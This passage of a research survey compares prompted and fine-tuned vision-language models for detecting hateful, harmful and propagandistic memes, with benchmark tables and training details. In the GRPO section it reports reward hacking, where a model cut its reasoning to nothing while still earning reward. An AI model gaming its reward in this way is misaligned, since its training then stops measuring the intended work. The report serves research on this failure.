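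The third part combines the branches according to their uncertainty. Each branch produces a non-negative amount of evidence for each label. Adding 1 to each amount and dividing by the new total gives the probabilities, and dividing the number of labels by the same total gives the uncertainty. Suppose the local branch produces 8 units of evidence for "harmful" and none for "harmless". The amounts become 9 and 1, so the probability of "harmful" is 0.9 and the uncertainty is 2/10, or 0.2. If the global branch produces 0.5 units for "harmful" and 1.5 for "harmless", its probability of "harmful" is 0.375 and its uncertainty is 0.5. A final network takes the evidence and uncertainty from both branches, along with the squared difference between their probabilities, and makes the decision. It can learn to give more weight to the local branch in cases like this, where that branch is less uncertain.

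The paper added the components one at a time on HarMeme:

| Version | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Global branch only | 84.6% | 78.1 |
| With local branch | 85.9% | 79.5 |
| With evidence-based fusion | 87.2% | 81.5 |
| With a training loss for the matching | 88.0% | 83.7 |

The global branch alone achieves most of the full model's performance, so a simple classifier on frozen CLIP features is a strong baseline. The local branch's first gain of 1.4 F1 points is smaller than the variation between runs of the global-only version, but the total gain of 5.6 points is much larger.

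MemePIVOT also beat a fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL on HarMeme, 88.0% to 83.3%, as well as every prompted model in the paper. But better fine-tuning might have raised the scores of the fine-tuned competitors. LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 72.9% in this comparison, but 79.1% when Mei and colleagues fine-tuned it on the same dataset. Their LMM-RGCL scored 88.1%, about the same as MemePIVOT.

Freezing restricts MemePIVOT more than it does a large multimodal model, because both the image and text encoders are frozen. According to the paper, MemePIVOT can use slang, symbols and historical references only to the extent that CLIP already represents them. A classifier trained on memes about a recent event may learn that a certain phrase tends to be harmful without any representation of why.

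### Warm-up, borrowed reasoning and rewards

Kmainasi and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking in stages to reason about a meme, label it and then explain the label, all in one reply.

The first stage, the warm-up, is ordinary generative training on complete replies. In the simplest version, the replies contain only labels and explanations. A second version adds finer labels, such as "religion" for the group attacked and "dehumanizing" for the type of attack. The third adds distilled reasoning, which is step-by-step reasoning written by a stronger model for the smaller one to imitate.

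GPT-4.1 was given the correct labels when it wrote this reasoning, so it was justifying a known answer. The smaller model learns how to argue well for the right label, but it may not learn how to find that label. Human reviewers rated the reasoning for 200 Hateful Memes examples above 4.6 out of 5 on each of four measures, including faithfulness to the meme.

The warm-up loss counts every token equally, but the label is only a word or two, while the explanation alone runs to about 100 words. A model can therefore reduce its loss considerably by imitating the style of the explanations, without predicting the labels more accurately.

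The next stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own replies and training makes the better ones more likely. Kmainasi and colleagues used a method called group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. For each meme, the model writes 16 replies, and a formula gives each one a reward with five parts:

| Part of the reward | Weight | What earns it |
|---|---|---|
| Format | 0.35 | Reasoning, label and explanation in the required layout |
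| Label | 0.35 | The correct label |
| Similarity | 0.12 | An explanation worded like the reference explanation |
| Reasoning length | 0.10 | Reasoning that reaches a minimum length |
| Explanation length | 0.08 | An explanation of about 100 words |

GRPO then compares each reply with the others for the same meme. The advantage of a reply is

advantage = (its reward − the group's mean reward) / the group's standard deviation

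Training raises the probability of replies with a positive advantage and lowers it for the rest. A cap on the size of each step and a penalty for drifting from the warmed-up model keep the changes small.

If 12 of the 16 replies have the right label and all are otherwise equally good, each correct reply has an advantage of 0.58 and each wrong one −1.73, so the rarer wrong replies each get a stronger correction. If all 16 have the same label, right or wrong, the label part of the reward cancels out and the model learns nothing about the label from that meme. Dividing by the standard deviation still enlarges any remaining differences, so the smaller parts of the reward determine the advantages.

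The reward includes a term for reasoning length because, without it, replies got steadily shorter during GRPO while the reward kept rising, mainly on ArMeme. The model was shortening its reasoning, sometimes to nothing, and still receiving the reward for the label, format and explanation. No other part of the reward depended on the content of the reasoning, so omitting it didn't lower the reward, an example of reward hacking. Starting from distilled reasoning reduced the problem but didn't remove it.

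The added term pays in full once the reasoning reaches the minimum length:

length reward = 1 if L ≥ 150, otherwise exp(−(L − 150)² / (2 × 50²))

Reasoning a third shorter than the minimum length receives a reward of 0.61, and empty reasoning receives about 0.01. The reward doesn't increase beyond the minimum, so padding doesn't raise it. The length term stopped the collapse, but it measures only length, so a long, useless argument receives the same reward as a good one.

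These are the results on the unseen Hateful Memes test set:

| Training | Accuracy | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Warm-up: labels and explanations | 77.0% | 0.75 |
| Warm-up: finer labels added | 78.1% | 0.77 |
| Warm-up: distilled reasoning added | 79.2% | 0.78 |
| GRPO with no warm-up | 76.8% | 0.75 |
| GRPO after labels and explanations | 80.4% | 0.78 |
| GRPO after finer labels | 81.1% | 0.79 |
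| GRPO after distilled reasoning | 81.2% | 0.79 |
| The same, with the length term | 82.0% | 0.80 |

The full recipe adds five points of accuracy to the simplest warm-up, but the value of each step is less certain. Distilled reasoning improved the warm-up by 1.1 points, but its advantage shrank to 0.1 points after GRPO. The length term added 0.8 points, or 16 memes out of 2,000, in a single training run. GRPO's gain over the distilled warm-up was statistically significant only with the length term.

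On Hateful Memes, GRPO with no warm-up did about as well as the simplest warm-up, but on ArMeme it failed almost completely. The reward can correct how the model interprets a meme, as it did with one that mocks a baby with a visible medical condition by suggesting that the parents are cousins. Before GRPO, the model explained the meme as dark humour about a family surprise and labelled it not hateful. Afterwards, it recognised the joke as an attack and labelled the meme hateful. The final supervised model still missed 27% of the hateful memes.

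Kmainasi and colleagues also tried to continue training the model without labels. The model wrote several replies to each of 2,000 new memes and was rewarded for those that agreed with the majority. On Hateful Memes, this made it less likely to label a meme hateful. The share of hateful memes it found fell from 72.9% to 64.4%, while accuracy barely changed, from 82.0% to 81.8%. Rewarding agreement with the majority had reinforced the model's existing bias towards the more common label.

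### When explaining first costs accuracy

It seems natural that a model should decide better after explaining the meme to itself, and chain-of-thought did help most prompted models. Fine-tuned models can behave differently. Mei, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *ExPO-HM*, compared models that write the label directly with models that explain first. They trained Qwen2.5-VL with rank-64 LoRA and a frozen vision encoder. The macro-F1 scores for the 7-billion-parameter version, on a scale of 100, were:

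| Training and answer format | Hateful Memes | MAMI | PrideMM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on labels, answers directly | 75.0 | 78.1 | 75.6 |
| Trained on labels, explains first | 74.5 | 72.8 | 68.3 |
| GRPO, explains first | 74.5 | 76.8 | 73.2 |
| ExPO-HM, explains first | 81.1 | 82.3 | 78.7 |

The second row somewhat exaggerates how much explaining lowers the score, because that model was trained only to write labels and the researchers asked it for an explanation only at test time. They also trained a version on explanations, but it scored lower still. GRPO is a fairer test because it rewards the model for replies that explain first. It still trails direct answers by 0.5 to 2.4 points. With the 3-billion-parameter model, the gap on Hateful Memes was 8.5 points.

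Mei and colleagues give two reasons. First, the explanations often miss the group under attack or the kind of attack. If the model has described a dehumanising comparison as a joke about animals, "harmless" becomes the likely next word. A model that answers directly doesn't have to put the right interpretation into words first. Second, a reward for the right yes-or-no label contains very little information. It doesn't show which part of an explanation was wrong, and a bad explanation that happens to end in the right label still gets the full reward.

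MemeLens, the unified model from Shahroor and colleagues, writes the label before the explanation. Because a language model generates each word from the words before it, a poor explanation cannot change the label, but the explanation may only be a justification after the fact.

ExPO-HM still has the model write its explanation before the label, but changes the training. In the warm-up, the model learns to choose from a policy manual that lists attack types and protected groups with a short definition of each. A person wrote the manual from the dataset's guidelines. The first half of GRPO then uses only these finer categories, and the second half uses an equal mix of them and yes-or-no labels.

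The third change rewards explanations that lead to a clear and correct decision. After each explanation, the researchers measure how evenly the model spreads its probability over the possible decisions, using entropy:

H = −Σ p log p

For a yes-or-no decision, H is about 0.1 when the model is 98% sure and 0.5 when it is 80% sure. A correct decision earns a bonus of 0.2 if H is at most 0.1, and the bonus shrinks to zero as H rises to 0.5. A wrong decision loses 0.05 if the model was very sure, but earns up to 0.2 if it was unsure. The model should therefore be confident only when its explanation supports the right answer.

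On Hateful Memes, the policy manual raised macro-F1 from GRPO's 74.5 to 75.8, the ordering of tasks raised it to 78.4, and the entropy reward raised it to 81.1. The manual had a much larger effect on identifying the type of attack, where F1 rose from 61.2 to 70.8. The warm-up also affected the results of later reinforcement learning. A model warmed up on yes-or-no labels alone had a macro-F1 of 74.1, close to the 74.3 of a model warmed up with the manual, but after the same reinforcement learning the first model scored 73.5 and the second 81.1.

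Even with the entropy reward, the model gave its wrong answers with high confidence. Mean entropy on the validation set was 0.048 for wrong answers and 0.019 for right ones. That is a clear difference, but 0.048 still corresponds to about 99% confidence in a yes-or-no decision. People rated ExPO-HM's explanations 2.2 out of 4 for helpfulness, compared with 1.6 for plain GRPO. On their scale, 2 means an explanation a moderator could use only after major edits.

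ExPO-HM's lead over the model that answers directly isn't all due to explaining, because that model had neither the policy manual nor reinforcement learning. RA-HMD (the later name of LMM-RGCL), a stronger direct classifier, came much closer. With the same 7-billion-parameter model, it scored 80.2 on Hateful Memes, 81.0 on MAMI and 77.8 on PrideMM. ExPO-HM beat it by only 0.9 to 1.3 points, on test sets of 1,000 memes or fewer.

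## How large the gap is on hate, harm and other categories

The broadest comparison is MemeLens, which covers 20 tasks, from hate and misogyny to metaphor, and tests the same model both ways on all of them. Its 38 datasets are really label sets drawn from about 15 collections. MAMI counts five times, once each for misogyny, objectification, shaming, stereotypes and violence. Shahroor and colleagues first removed about 92,000 images without readable text, which left 178,000 examples for training and 40,000 for testing. The test sets range from 61 memes to almost 12,000, and each counts equally in the averages:

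| Model | Accuracy | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, prompted | 55.1% | 0.482 |
| GPT-4.1, prompted | 61.2% | 0.533 |
| Multilingual BERT, fine-tuned on the text alone | 65.0% | 0.460 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, fine-tuned per dataset | 71.0% | 0.580 |

Fine-tuning raised Qwen's macro-F1 by about 0.10, and a single model trained on all 38 label sets scored higher still, at 0.625. Zero-shot GPT-4.1 scored about halfway between Qwen before and after fine-tuning.

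The gap looks wider in accuracy, at almost 16 points, probably because a fine-tuned model learns how common each label is, and favouring the common labels helps accuracy more than macro-F1. BERT is an extreme case. Without access to the images, it scored nearly four points higher than GPT-4.1 on accuracy but 0.07 lower on macro-F1.

### Five categories and the number of labels

Shahroor and colleagues group the label sets into five categories and give Qwen's average macro-F1 for each. *MemeLens-VLM*, the Qatar Computing Research Institute's release page for the unified model, lists the permitted labels for most tasks, so readers can also see which categories go beyond yes-or-no questions.

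| Category | Label sets | With three or more labels | Prompted | Fine-tuned | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety (hate, harm, abuse) | 17 | 5 | 0.52 | 0.57 | 0.05 |
| Social bias (mostly misogyny) | 7 | 1 | 0.61 | 0.69 | 0.08 |
| Misinformation | 3 | 1 | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.03 |
| Information and intent | 7 | 4 | 0.32 | 0.53 | 0.21 |
| Humour and sarcasm | 4 | 2 | 0.30 | 0.46 | 0.16 |

Macro-F1 tends to fall as the number of labels grows, whatever the model. Random guessing among equally common labels would score about 0.50 with two labels, 0.25 with four and 0.20 with five. The fine-tuned models average 0.69 on the 25 yes-or-no label sets and 0.35 on the 13 with more labels (calculated from the paper's scores for each dataset). Within the information and intent category, they average 0.72 on the three yes-or-no sets and 0.40 on the other four. So the 0.53 for this category doesn't show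 that the models are worse at recognizing intent than misogyny.

The number of labels explains the low scores in the last two categories better than it explains the wide gaps. If extra labels only compressed the range of scores, the gaps should shrink as the scores fall.

The wide gaps are more likely due to graded labels. A prompt can name four levels of offensiveness, as the one on QCRI's page does, without saying where one level ends and the next begins, while a fine-tuned model can learn those boundaries from examples. But the safety category also includes graded labels and has a small gap, and Shahroor and colleagues don't give prompted scores for each dataset, so their results can't show whether graded labels are the cause.

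Some of the small gaps reflect poor fine-tuning. On a set of Islamophobic memes with 515 training examples, the fine-tuned Qwen had an accuracy of 51% and a macro-F1 of 0.34, about what it would get by always giving the same answer. BERT reached a macro-F1 of 0.63 from the text alone. Matching that score would have raised Qwen's safety average by almost 0.02. The misinformation average is even more fragile, because two of its three label sets are Romanian, with 93 test memes each.

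### Hate

The gap on Hateful Memes is much wider than the safety average. On the unseen test set, Kmainasi and colleagues got a macro-F1 of 0.630 by prompting Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct and 0.77 by training it with a classification head. Chain-of-thought raised the prompted score only to 0.652. GPT-4.1, a stronger model, scored 0.700 with a plain prompt and 0.719 with chain-of-thought, which closes almost two-thirds of the gap between Qwen with a plain prompt and the trained Qwen.

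Kmainasi and colleagues list a higher accuracy, 77.0%, for a prompted Llama-4-Scout, but this is incompatible with the macro-F1 of 0.58 they report beside it. An accuracy of 77.0% means 460 errors on 2,000 memes, and macro-F1 is lowest if all 460 are missed hateful memes. The model would then have found 290 of the 750 hateful memes and raised no false alarms, for an F1 of 0.56 on hateful memes and 0.84 on the others. The lowest possible macro-F1 is therefore 0.70. At least one of the published figures must be wrong, so GPT-4.1 is the safer benchmark for prompting.

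The fine-tuned score also varies with the training method. In MemeLens, the same Qwen model with a classification head scored 0.74 on the same test set when trained with LoRA instead of full updates to the language model.

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learn Before You Judge*, made the same kind of comparison with the smaller Qwen2.5-VL-3B on three datasets, and *AHA-Memes* adds one for Arabic. All of these tests have yes-or-no labels, so their macro-F1 scores are easier to compare than the MemeLens averages:

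| Test | Model | Prompted | Fine-tuned | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful Memes, unseen test | Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.63 | 0.77 | 0.14 |
| Hateful Memes, unseen test | Gemma-3-12B | 0.65 | 0.74 | 0.09 |
| Hateful Memes, near-balanced test | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 0.62 | 0.71 | 0.09 |
| PrideMM | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.10 |
| AHA-Memes | Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.64 | 0.77 | 0.13 |
| MAMI | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 0.57 | 0.77 | 0.20 |

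For hate in general, ordinary fine-tuning of a small model on a few thousand labeled memes improves scores by roughly 0.09 to 0.14 over prompting. More elaborate training can add to these gains. Xu and colleagues' method, ProKDA, trains the model first on background explanations that AI agents wrote with the help of Wikipedia, then on the labels alone, and finally on extra rounds of the memes about which it was least confident. This raised macro-F1 from 0.71 to 0.80 on Hateful Memes, about as large a gain as that from prompting to ordinary fine-tuning, but added only about 0.01 on MAMI and PrideMM.

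The 0.20 gap on MAMI, the misogyny dataset, arises partly because the prompted model gave one answer much more often than the other. Its accuracy was 61.8% and its macro-F1 was 0.57, a difference large enough on a balanced test set to show this imbalance.

Larger prompted models nearly close the gap on misogyny. Xu and colleagues report that ALARM, a training-free system built on the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL, scored 0.813 on MAMI. The best trained system in their comparison, the 7-billion-parameter ExPO-HM, scored 0.823. ALARM was further behind on Hateful Memes, at 0.758 against 0.811. Misogyny may be easier to recognise from a general understanding of the word, while Hateful Memes covers many groups and includes confounders designed to mislead.

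### Missed hate in Arabic

AHA-Memes also reports how many of the hateful memes each model found. Its test set has 1,000 memes, 337 of them hateful.

| Model | Accuracy | Macro-F1 | Hateful memes found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B, prompted | 74.3% | 0.643 | 31.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, five examples in the prompt | 77.1% | 0.708 | 45.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, fine-tuned | 79.7% | 0.768 | 65.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted | 77.4% | 0.711 | 45.7% |
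| GPT-5, prompted | 74.1% | 0.628 | 28.2% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, prompted | 69.4% | 0.499 | 10.4% |

Fine-tuning raised Qwen's accuracy by 5.4 points, but it doubled the number of hateful memes found, from 107 to 221. False alarms also rose, from 27 to 87 of the 663 harmless memes (calculated from the reported scores). A moderator who mainly wants to catch hate would see a much bigger improvement than the gain in accuracy suggests.

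Giving the small model five well-chosen examples produced about half of the macro-F1 gain from fine-tuning and brought it level with Gemini 2.5 Pro. With a single example, it did worse than with none. Newer models were not always better, since Gemini 3.5 Flash missed nine out of ten hateful memes.

In the missed hateful memes that the researchers inspected, Gemini 2.5 Pro read the Arabic dialect and recognised the picture correctly, but treated implied sectarian, religious or misogynistic attacks as humour or satire. Some of the memes it wrongly flagged were crude jokes that the annotators considered offensive but not hateful.

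The advantage of fine-tuning disappeared when the task became more detailed. AHA-Memes also has models sort memes into ten categories, mostly types of attack such as mocking and dehumanisation, along with humour and sarcasm. Gemini 2.5 Pro had a macro-F1 of 0.340, just ahead of the fine-tuned Qwen's 0.334, while Qwen without fine-tuning got 0.176. The rare categories provided few examples for fine-tuning. Only ten training memes call for excluding a group, and only 57 present a group as inferior. A large model whose general training covers these concepts can do as well without examples, although 0.34 is a poor score for either approach.

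### Hate against harm

MemeCF, the dataset that *Small Cues, Big Consequences* introduced in September 2026, shows a striking difference between hate and harm. These are the accuracies:

| Classifier | Hate | Harm |
|---|---|---|
| Always answering "yes" | 55.2% | 53.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, prompted | 68.8% | 60.3% |
| Gemma 3 12B, prompted | 70.4% | 62.7% |
| BERT, trained on the text alone | 63.1% | 73.1% |
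| HateCLIPper, trained | 71.1% | 84.9% |
| MemePIVOT, trained | 71.4% | 86.9% |

The prompted Gemma came within one point of MemePIVOT on hate, a difference of about five memes out of 493. It also beat five of the eight trained classifiers that use both image and text. On harm, it scored 24 points below MemePIVOT and below even BERT. These are different models, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training, but a difference in architecture is unlikely to explain why the gap is so much larger for harm.

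The prompted models did worse on harm than on hate, while the trained models did much better on harm. The trained models' better results may have to do with where the memes came from. About half of the hate memes are from Hateful Memes, whose confounders make shortcuts unreliable. The harm memes are from HarMeme and the newer GuardHarMem, where a classifier can probably learn more from recurring words and topics.

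The prompted models mostly raised too many false alarms. Gemma labelled 319 of the 453 memes in the harm test harmful, including 124 of the 213 harmless ones (calculated from its accuracy and F1). Changing the cut-off wouldn't have helped much, because its AUROC was only 62.8, against 94.3 for MemePIVOT.

MemeCF's examples suggest why a general idea of harm is a poor guide to its labels. The memes labelled harmful include a matchstick figure kicking a cigarette, because it refers to smoking, and a joke about drinking "responsibly". Those labelled harmless include the words "shoot them" over a picture of boys playing a video game. People could reasonably disagree about the first two, and a cautious model might flag the third because of its words. A classifier trained on a couple of thousand such labels can learn the pattern even where it differs from a general idea of harm.

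How the researchers selected the memes also matters. They took memes from six existing datasets and had GPT-5.5 relabel each one, identify the detail that decided the label, and describe a small change that would reverse it. Three other models, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, then checked the results. The researchers kept only memes with valid labels and confidence scores of at least 0.9, then reviewed these by hand to remove ambiguous or unreliable ones.

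MemeCF therefore leaves out many of the borderline memes that a real moderator would face, and its labels come from a language model, though people reviewed them. Both might favour prompted models. They may have done so on hate, where the gap nearly vanished, but they didn't close the gap on harm. The results are also weak evidence of how often either kind of model would agree with human annotators working from scratch.

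### Frontier models on HarMeme

Human annotators labeled the memes in HarMeme. *Small Cues, Big Consequences* tested four of the most capable general models of spring 2026 on HarMeme's 354 test memes. The researchers picked the models from the leaderboard of MMMU-Pro, a difficult test of reasoning about images, and ran them with high or medium reasoning effort. The prompt gave a one-sentence version of HarMeme's definition and asked for only a 0 or 1.

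The last two columns are calculated from the reported scores. For the prompted models these include AUROC, which again is only the average of the success rates on harmful and harmless memes:

| Model | Accuracy | Harmful memes found | Harmless memes flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answering "harmless" | 65.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Kimi K2.6, prompted | 61.8% | about 20% | about 15% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, prompted | 68.4% | 25% | 8% |
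| GPT-5.5, prompted | 69.5% | 31% | 10% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, prompted | 78.8% | 74% | 19% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, fine-tuned | 83.3% | 86% | 18% |
| MemePIVOT, trained | 88.0% | about 88% | about 12% |

GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were only a few points more accurate than a program that calls everything harmless, and Kimi K2.6 was less accurate than that program. Claude Opus 4.6 was much more accurate, but the fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL found 15 more harmful memes than Claude did, with almost the same number of false alarms. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen, according to the appendix, but its result is easy to mistake for a zero-shot one because the paper marks it with the same symbol that it uses for zero-shot models in another table.

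GPT-5.5, which wrote MemeCF's labels, found fewer than a third of the memes that HarMeme's annotators considered harmful. Some of MemeCF's harm memes come from HarMeme. High scores for harm on the two datasets may therefore require rather different judgements, even though MemePIVOT scored highly on both after training on each.

More detailed prompts might improve these results. With Pan and colleagues' written guidelines, described earlier, the much smaller Qwen2.5-14B scored 83.6% on HarMeme, nearly five points more than Claude Opus 4.6 scored with a one-sentence prompt. None of these studies gave the same guidelines to a frontier model. The four models are also from the spring, so newer ones may do better.

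Xu and colleagues left commercial models out of their comparison because safety filters may block answers about the most harmful memes, the ones moderators most need to classify.

### Relabelling the same memes

A larger test of harm gives similar results. In *From Recognition to Reasoning*, Gu, Yu and colleagues (2025) combined five datasets, including Hateful Memes, HarMeme and MAMI, into MemeMind, a collection of 43,223 English and Chinese memes. They relabelled every meme under one definition of harm, which covers discrimination, offensive content, violence, vulgarity and antagonism (deliberately provoking social conflict). About 45% of the memes are harmful by this definition. They have since updated the paper with newer models.

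| Model | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 (harmful) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-plus, prompted | 77.4% | 92.3% | 51.0% | 65.7 |
| GPT-5.5, prompted | 77.9% | 87.0% | 57.4% | 69.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B, prompted | 78.4% | 81.2% | 63.3% | 71.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, fine-tuned | 83.9% | 80.5% | 82.7% | 81.6 |
| MemeGuard | 87.4% | 84.0% | 87.5% | 85.7 |

The prompted models were usually right when they called a meme harmful, but they missed between 37% and 49% of the harmful ones. Ordinary fine-tuning caught far more of them, with somewhat lower precision. Gu and colleagues built MemeGuard on the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen, adding training on descriptions and step-by-step reasoning, followed by reinforcement learning.

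Without training, that 7-billion-parameter model had an accuracy of 71.9% and an F1 of 70.6. Its F1 was higher than GPT-5.5's even though its accuracy was six points lower, because F1 on the harmful class gives more weight to finding harmful memes. Which model is better when only prompted depends on whether missed harmful memes or false alarms are worse.

Gu and colleagues also applied MemeGuard's training to two other small models, InternVL3-8B and MiniCPM-V-2.6. The three models' F1 scores ranged from 59.9 to 75.2 when only prompted, and from 85.6 to 85.7 after training. Training nearly eliminated the differences between the models, as one would expect if most of the gain comes from learning this dataset's labeling criteria.

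The relabelling for MemeMind gives an idea of how much judgements of harm can differ. Gu and colleagues changed 36.2% of the labels from Hateful Memes and 36.5% of those from HarMeme. A program that reproduced HarMeme's original labels perfectly would therefore agree with the new ones only about 63% of the time. Claude Opus 4.6 agreed with the original labels on 78.8% of the test memes, more often than MemeMind's labels do, although the two figures cover different portions of HarMeme.

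MemeMind's labels also come partly from models. GPT-4o wrote the first version, and two other models checked it. Where the models agreed, on 88.6% of the memes, experts reviewed the labels and corrected about 16% of them. Experts labelled the rest from scratch. GPT-4o therefore proposed, and people accepted, roughly three-quarters of the final labels. Even on these labels, GPT-5.5 scored six points lower than a fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter model.

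## Propaganda

A meme can count as propaganda without attacking or injuring anyone, which makes the category harder to define than hate or harm, so most datasets ask annotators to look for named persuasion techniques. *SemEval-2021 Task 6* (2021), a contest on English memes, used 22 techniques for image and text together and 20 for the text alone. In one example, the image appeals to fear and the text contains exaggeration.

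### Persuasion techniques

A few techniques account for most of the labels. Mahmoud and Nakov (2024), in *BERTastic at SemEval-2024 Task 4*, counted them in 9,050 English training memes from a later contest in the same series. These are some of them, with short definitions:

| Technique | What it means | Memes |
|---|---|---|
| Smears | Damaging someone's reputation | 4,401 |
| Loaded language | Using emotionally charged words | 2,192 |
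| Transfer | Attaching the feelings people have about one thing to another | 1,882 |
| Flag-waving | Appealing to pride in a nation or group | 995 |
| Causal oversimplification | Giving one cause for something that has several | 338 |
| Obfuscation | Being vague on purpose | 67 |

In that contest, a meme is propagandistic if it contains any technique, even if it is truthful and polite. In an invented example, a mayor stands in front of the national flag at the door of a new library, and the caption gives two true facts: "The library opened in May. Reading scores rose in June. Thank you, Mayor Lund."

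An annotator might start with the wording, which contains no insults or charged words, so smears and loaded language don't apply. The argument is a causal oversimplification because putting the two facts side by side suggests that the library raised the scores, although a month is a short time and schools, parents and the test itself also affect scores. The picture uses transfer because the flag gives the mayor some of the respect people feel for their country. Either technique is enough to make the meme propagandistic. If the meme had only the first sentence and a plain photograph of the building, it would contain no technique and be labeled non-propagandistic.

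People find it easier to agree on whether a meme uses any propaganda technique than on which one it uses. In *UkrMeme*, Andrushko, Schmitt and Solopova (2026) had two native speakers label 200 Ukrainian wartime memes with the 22 techniques. Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, was 0.78 for the label "no propaganda", 0.51 for smears and only 0.15 for loaded language. The researchers attribute the low value for loaded language to its rarity in these memes. They stress that they see the memes as a form of grassroots resilience that uses the same techniques as propaganda, and not as propaganda in the usual sense.

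Prompted models did poorly at naming the techniques in these memes. GPT-4.1-mini, the best of the four, had a hierarchical F1 of 0.384, compared with 0.256 for random guesses weighted by label frequency. Hierarchical F1 gives partial credit for choosing a technique from the right family. On English memes that the researchers had translated into Ukrainian, the same model scored 0.613, compared with 0.376 for random guesses. The two Qwen models listed too many techniques on the native memes, often finding persuasion where the annotators had found none.

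### Four labels in ArMeme

ArMeme's annotators did not label techniques. They sorted each image directly into propaganda, not propaganda, not-meme or "other". Kmainasi and colleagues tested prompted and trained models on its 1,134 test images, and these are the main results:

| Model | Accuracy | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Always answering "not propaganda" | 65.8% | 0.198 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, prompted | 30.2% | 0.259 |
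| Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, prompted with chain-of-thought | 64.6% | 0.388 |
| GPT-4.1, prompted | 69.7% | 0.350 |
| ResNet-101, trained on images alone | 65.8% | 0.198 |
| XLM-RoBERTa, trained on text alone | 71.5% | 0.509 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, trained with a classification head | 76.6% | 0.594 |
| Gemma-3-12B, trained with a classification head | 74.8% | 0.597 |
| Reinforcement learning without a warm-up | 70.9% | 0.332 |
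| Full reinforcement-learning recipe | 72.6% | 0.597 |
| The same, with further training on unlabelled memes | 72.8% | 0.612 |

GPT-4.1 reached 69.7% accuracy, with only 44 more correct answers than a program that always answers "not propaganda". The paper's summary table lists GPT-4.1's macro-F1 of 0.350 as the best zero-shot score, but the detailed results include 0.388 for Qwen with chain-of-thought. The higher score is the fairer one to compare with training, and it is about 0.21 below the score for the same model with a trained head. The corresponding gap on Hateful Memes was about 0.12.

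XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual text classifier that received no images, also beat every prompted model. The text-only classifiers averaged 0.482 and the image-only ones 0.267, so most of the information a classifier can learn from this dataset seems to be in the text.

The full recipe, which includes an extra round on unlabelled memes, has the highest macro-F1 but still finds only 42% of the propaganda. The extra round raised macro-F1 from 0.597 to 0.612, a barely significant improvement (p = 0.047), and changed very few answers. The model correctly classified five more propaganda memes, two more not-memes and one more "other", but about six fewer "not propaganda" images (calculated from the reported recall for each class).

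Qwen with a plain classification head classified about 43 more images correctly than the full recipe. Its macro-F1 was lower by 0.018, and Gemma's by 0.015. The recipe may still be worth using for someone who wants explanations, but these results give little support to the claim that reasoning made the model much better at recognising propaganda.

Some of the labels are also debatable. In one meme labelled propaganda, a young man in an American-flag headscarf tells his father that he is officially on his way, and the father, in traditional Arab dress, wishes him a safe journey. According to the reference explanation, the meme manipulates cultural identity and family feeling. Before the extra round, the model's output described it as a light-hearted joke with no manipulative intent, and many people would probably agree.

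### When training fails

Training on labelled examples does not guarantee a useful classifier. ResNet-101, an older image network, has exactly the same accuracy, macro-F1 and weighted F1 as a classifier that always answers "not propaganda", so it almost certainly learned to give that answer every time. DINOv2, a newer image network, had the same 65.8% accuracy as ResNet-101 but a macro-F1 of 0.402. Kmainasi and colleagues kept the version of each single-medium classifier with the best validation accuracy, which can favour a model that ignores the small classes when class sizes are this unequal.

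Reinforcement learning without a supervised warm-up gave a similar but less extreme result. Its accuracy was higher than GPT-4.1's, but its macro-F1 was only 0.332, lower than that of Qwen-Instruct prompted with chain-of-thought. A model that almost never outputs the label "other" during training has few chances to learn when that label is correct.

Even the supervised warm-up did badly when it used only labels and explanations. Its accuracy was 64.2%, slightly below that of always giving the same answer, and its macro-F1 was 0.43. Adding persuasion techniques to the training replies raised macro-F1 to 0.51, and adding distilled reasoning raised it to 0.54. ArMeme has no technique labels, so GPT-4.1 and Llama-4-Scout were given the correct label for every meme and each listed its techniques. Gemini 3 Pro then merged the lists.

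After reinforcement learning, the model that had learned propaganda techniques scored lower at recognising propaganda (0.557) than the model that had not (0.579). Learning the techniques probably helped the model early in training but added little to what it could learn from the plain labels.

### What two extra classes change

Shahroor and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct with a classification head on a two-label version of ArMeme, and it scored 0.69. That is almost 0.10 higher than the four-label score, but the two-label task is also much easier. Always answering "not propaganda" scores 0.198 with four labels and about 0.42 or 0.43 with two, depending on whether one drops the not-meme and "other" images or merges them with "not propaganda". The trained model therefore beats this constant answer by a wider margin on the four-label task.

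The two small classes, "not-meme" and "other", also limit the macro-F1 of a model that never predicts them. Even if the model separates propaganda from non-propaganda perfectly, it scores zero on those two classes, and it must assign their 113 images to other classes, which lowers its precision. Its macro-F1 therefore cannot exceed 0.48.

This helps explain the low scores of prompted models. For instance, a prompted model has no good way to guess which memes a particular annotator failed to understand and therefore put in "other", while a trained model has about 200 examples of each small class to learn from. Part of the gap on four-label ArMeme therefore has little to do with propaganda. It is unclear how much, because Shahroor and colleagues don't report prompted models' scores on the two-label version.

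### A contest with three unseen languages

The best evidence for prompting comes from SemEval-2024 Task 4, a contest on persuasion techniques in memes. In one part, systems only had to decide whether a meme was propagandistic. The test memes were in English, Arabic, Bulgarian and North Macedonian, but the organisers provided only English ones for training (*BCAmirs at SemEval-2024 Task 4*, 2024).

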